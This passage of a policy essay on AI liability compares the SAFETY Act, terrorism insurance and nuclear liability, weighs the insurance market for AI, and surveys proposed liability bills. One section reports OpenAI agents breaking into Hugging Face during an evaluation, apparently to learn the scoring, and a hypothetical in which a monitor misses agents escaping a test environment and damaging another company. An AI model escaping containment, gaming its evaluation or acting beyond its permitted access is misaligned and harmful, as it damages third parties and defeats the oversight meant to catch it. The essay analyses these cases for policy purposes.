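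Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in the same year as the SAFETY Act. After insurers lost $32.5 billion on September 11, the government agreed to share future terrorism losses. As Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) explain, certain insurers must offer terrorism cover to businesses and pay claims up to a deductible. In a severe attack, the government pays most of the rest. If total losses stay below thresholds set by law, it must recover much or all of that money through surcharges on later premiums.

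| Law | Who pays first | Who pays after that |
|---|---|---|
| SAFETY Act | The seller's insurer, up to the cap | Nobody, unless victims have other insurance or can collect from the attacker |
| Price-Anderson Act | The nuclear operator's insurer | All reactor operators, then the federal government |
| Terrorism Risk Insurance Act | The business's insurer | Mostly the federal government, with total payouts limited to $100 billion a year |

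Allen prefers the nuclear model because the industry report found that the terrorism insurance program works in practice as a subsidy and may encourage risk-taking. Carpenter and colleagues want to copy that program's annual exercise, in which the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and requires insurers to estimate their losses. The estimate for one nuclear scenario was more than $240 billion. A similar exercise for AI would at least give Congress some basis for choosing a cap.

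Sebok's objection is sound, but a new law could meet it by capping an independent toolmaker's liability and having a pool funded by frontier developers pay the remaining claims. Weil notes, however, that COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, which no private pool could cover.

### Is liability really what holds the market back?

Congress passed the SAFETY Act because it believed fear of lawsuits was keeping useful products off the market. That may not be true of AI. Leading insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted", in a passage that Allen quotes. They note that existing policies pay some AI claims, and they expect a specialized insurance market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks.

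Allen cites evidence to the contrary. More than 60 insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from business policies, and state regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such requests. One insurer excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant might lose coverage just because the plaintiff's complaint mentions AI. Specialized AI policies exist, but they cover at most around $50 million.

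This shows that insurers are nervous, but it does not yet show how many policies will contain the exclusions, and it mostly concerns ordinary businesses that use AI. The case for a SAFETY Act for AI tools rests mainly on the premise that makers of AI safety tools are withholding products for fear of being sued, and neither side offers evidence of that. That evidence would still be missing if Abraham and Sharkey turned out to be wrong about insurance.

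A more basic doubt is whether insurers can improve safety at all. In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) found that cyber insurers did more to limit their customers' liability than to reduce the risk of attacks. Insurers had little data because most victims did not have to report incidents. They relied on questionnaires that missed important technical details and set most premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improved its security often paid no less. Some insurers brought in lawyers early to keep investigation findings out of later lawsuits. Schwarcz and Wolff expect many AI risks to be even harder to judge.

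Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, replies that cyber insurers have improved and now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on some basic security requirements. Trout also cites nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers put the chance of a serious incident at about one in 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right, while the government's estimate was one in 20,000. Trout's longer paper, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), concludes that insurers can do the most good with catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the customer, but that AI developers probably won't buy the right kind of insurance unless the law makes them.

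The nuclear example is encouraging, but it comes from an industry with a small number of similar plants. If Schwarcz and Wolff are right, Weil's insurance plan would be weaker than it looks. A SAFETY Act for AI would be too, because its liability cap would depend on how much coverage insurers, guessing at the risk, were willing to sell.

### An invented example: the monitor that missed an agent

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Weil wrote that the breach showed that safeguards had been weakened and containment had failed. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that the agents seemed to have acted mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

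In a hypothetical case, a developer running a similar test buys a monitoring tool from an independent vendor. The tool is meant to raise an alarm if an agent leaves the test environment. It records the agents' outgoing traffic but rates it as harmless, and the agents break into another company. Repairs and lost business cost that company $90 million, and it sues both the developer and the vendor. The vendor has $20 million of insurance.

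The SAFETY Act would almost certainly not protect the vendor. DHS must first have approved the tool as antiterrorism technology, and a monitor for misbehaving test agents doesn't obviously qualify. The vendor would have a better case if it had designed the tool to stop terrorists from using AI in cyberattacks. The Secretary would also have to declare the break-in an act of terrorism, although nobody meant to cause any loss. The definition requires an unlawful act, and the break-in may not have been unlawful. Stanciuc notes that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish for an agent acting on its own.

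Ordinary tort law would therefore apply, and the result is hard to predict. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) notes that responsibility could fall on the model's maker, a cloud provider, the company that deployed the agent or the user who gave it a task. Few precedents exist for dividing it, according to Eastland's *Trump’s AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (2026). California sued OpenAI over the real break-in in November 2026, the Los Angeles Times reported, so courts may soon begin to set precedents.

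To help this vendor, an AI version of the Act would have to cover tools that restrain AI systems, whether or not terrorism is involved. It would also need a trigger that does not depend on intent, such as losses above a set amount caused by an AI system's unauthorized actions. Preferably, it would also set a deadline for the official who decides.

The most dangerous provision to copy would be the one that, on DHS's reading, lets victims sue only the seller of an approved product. Under an AI law with that provision, the developer could argue that it was merely a customer of the monitor's vendor and so could not be sued. If a court agreed, the injured company could collect at most $20 million from the vendor and would bear the other $70 million itself, while the developer whose agents did the damage would pay nothing. The law would have to state that the developer remains fully liable. It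 should also exclude tools sold by a developer's own affiliates, or a developer could move its safety team into a subsidiary and claim the liability cap.

### Proposals for more liability

Several politicians want to increase liability for AI rather than limit it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is "that the creators are liable for what they build and generate". But the Trump administration wants to rely on existing liability law and opposes most new rules.

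The Future of Life Institute's two model bills, both templates for state legislatures, go much further. The catastrophe bill would bar developers from arguing in their defense that a model had acted autonomously. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that victims should not have to prove negligence when a few companies control the evidence. The institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (2026) also covers smaller harms. It treats frontier models as products, requires developers to keep safety records for six years, and lets courts draw unfavorable conclusions if the records are missing. Unlike a safe harbor, it would not let developers defeat a claim merely by complying with a regulation or a voluntary standard. Bills like these might also expand the market for safety tools by giving developers a stronger reason to buy them.

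Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). On October 7, 2026, Representative Lori Trahan released a draft of the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The draft would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care.

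Trahan does not oppose outside verification. In June she and Representative Jay Obernolte released the discussion draft that led to the FRONTIER Act, a House bill that would require the largest developers to hire licensed IVOs. If Congress enacted both of her proposals, those developers would have to undergo verification, but passing it would presumably not protect them from lawsuits.
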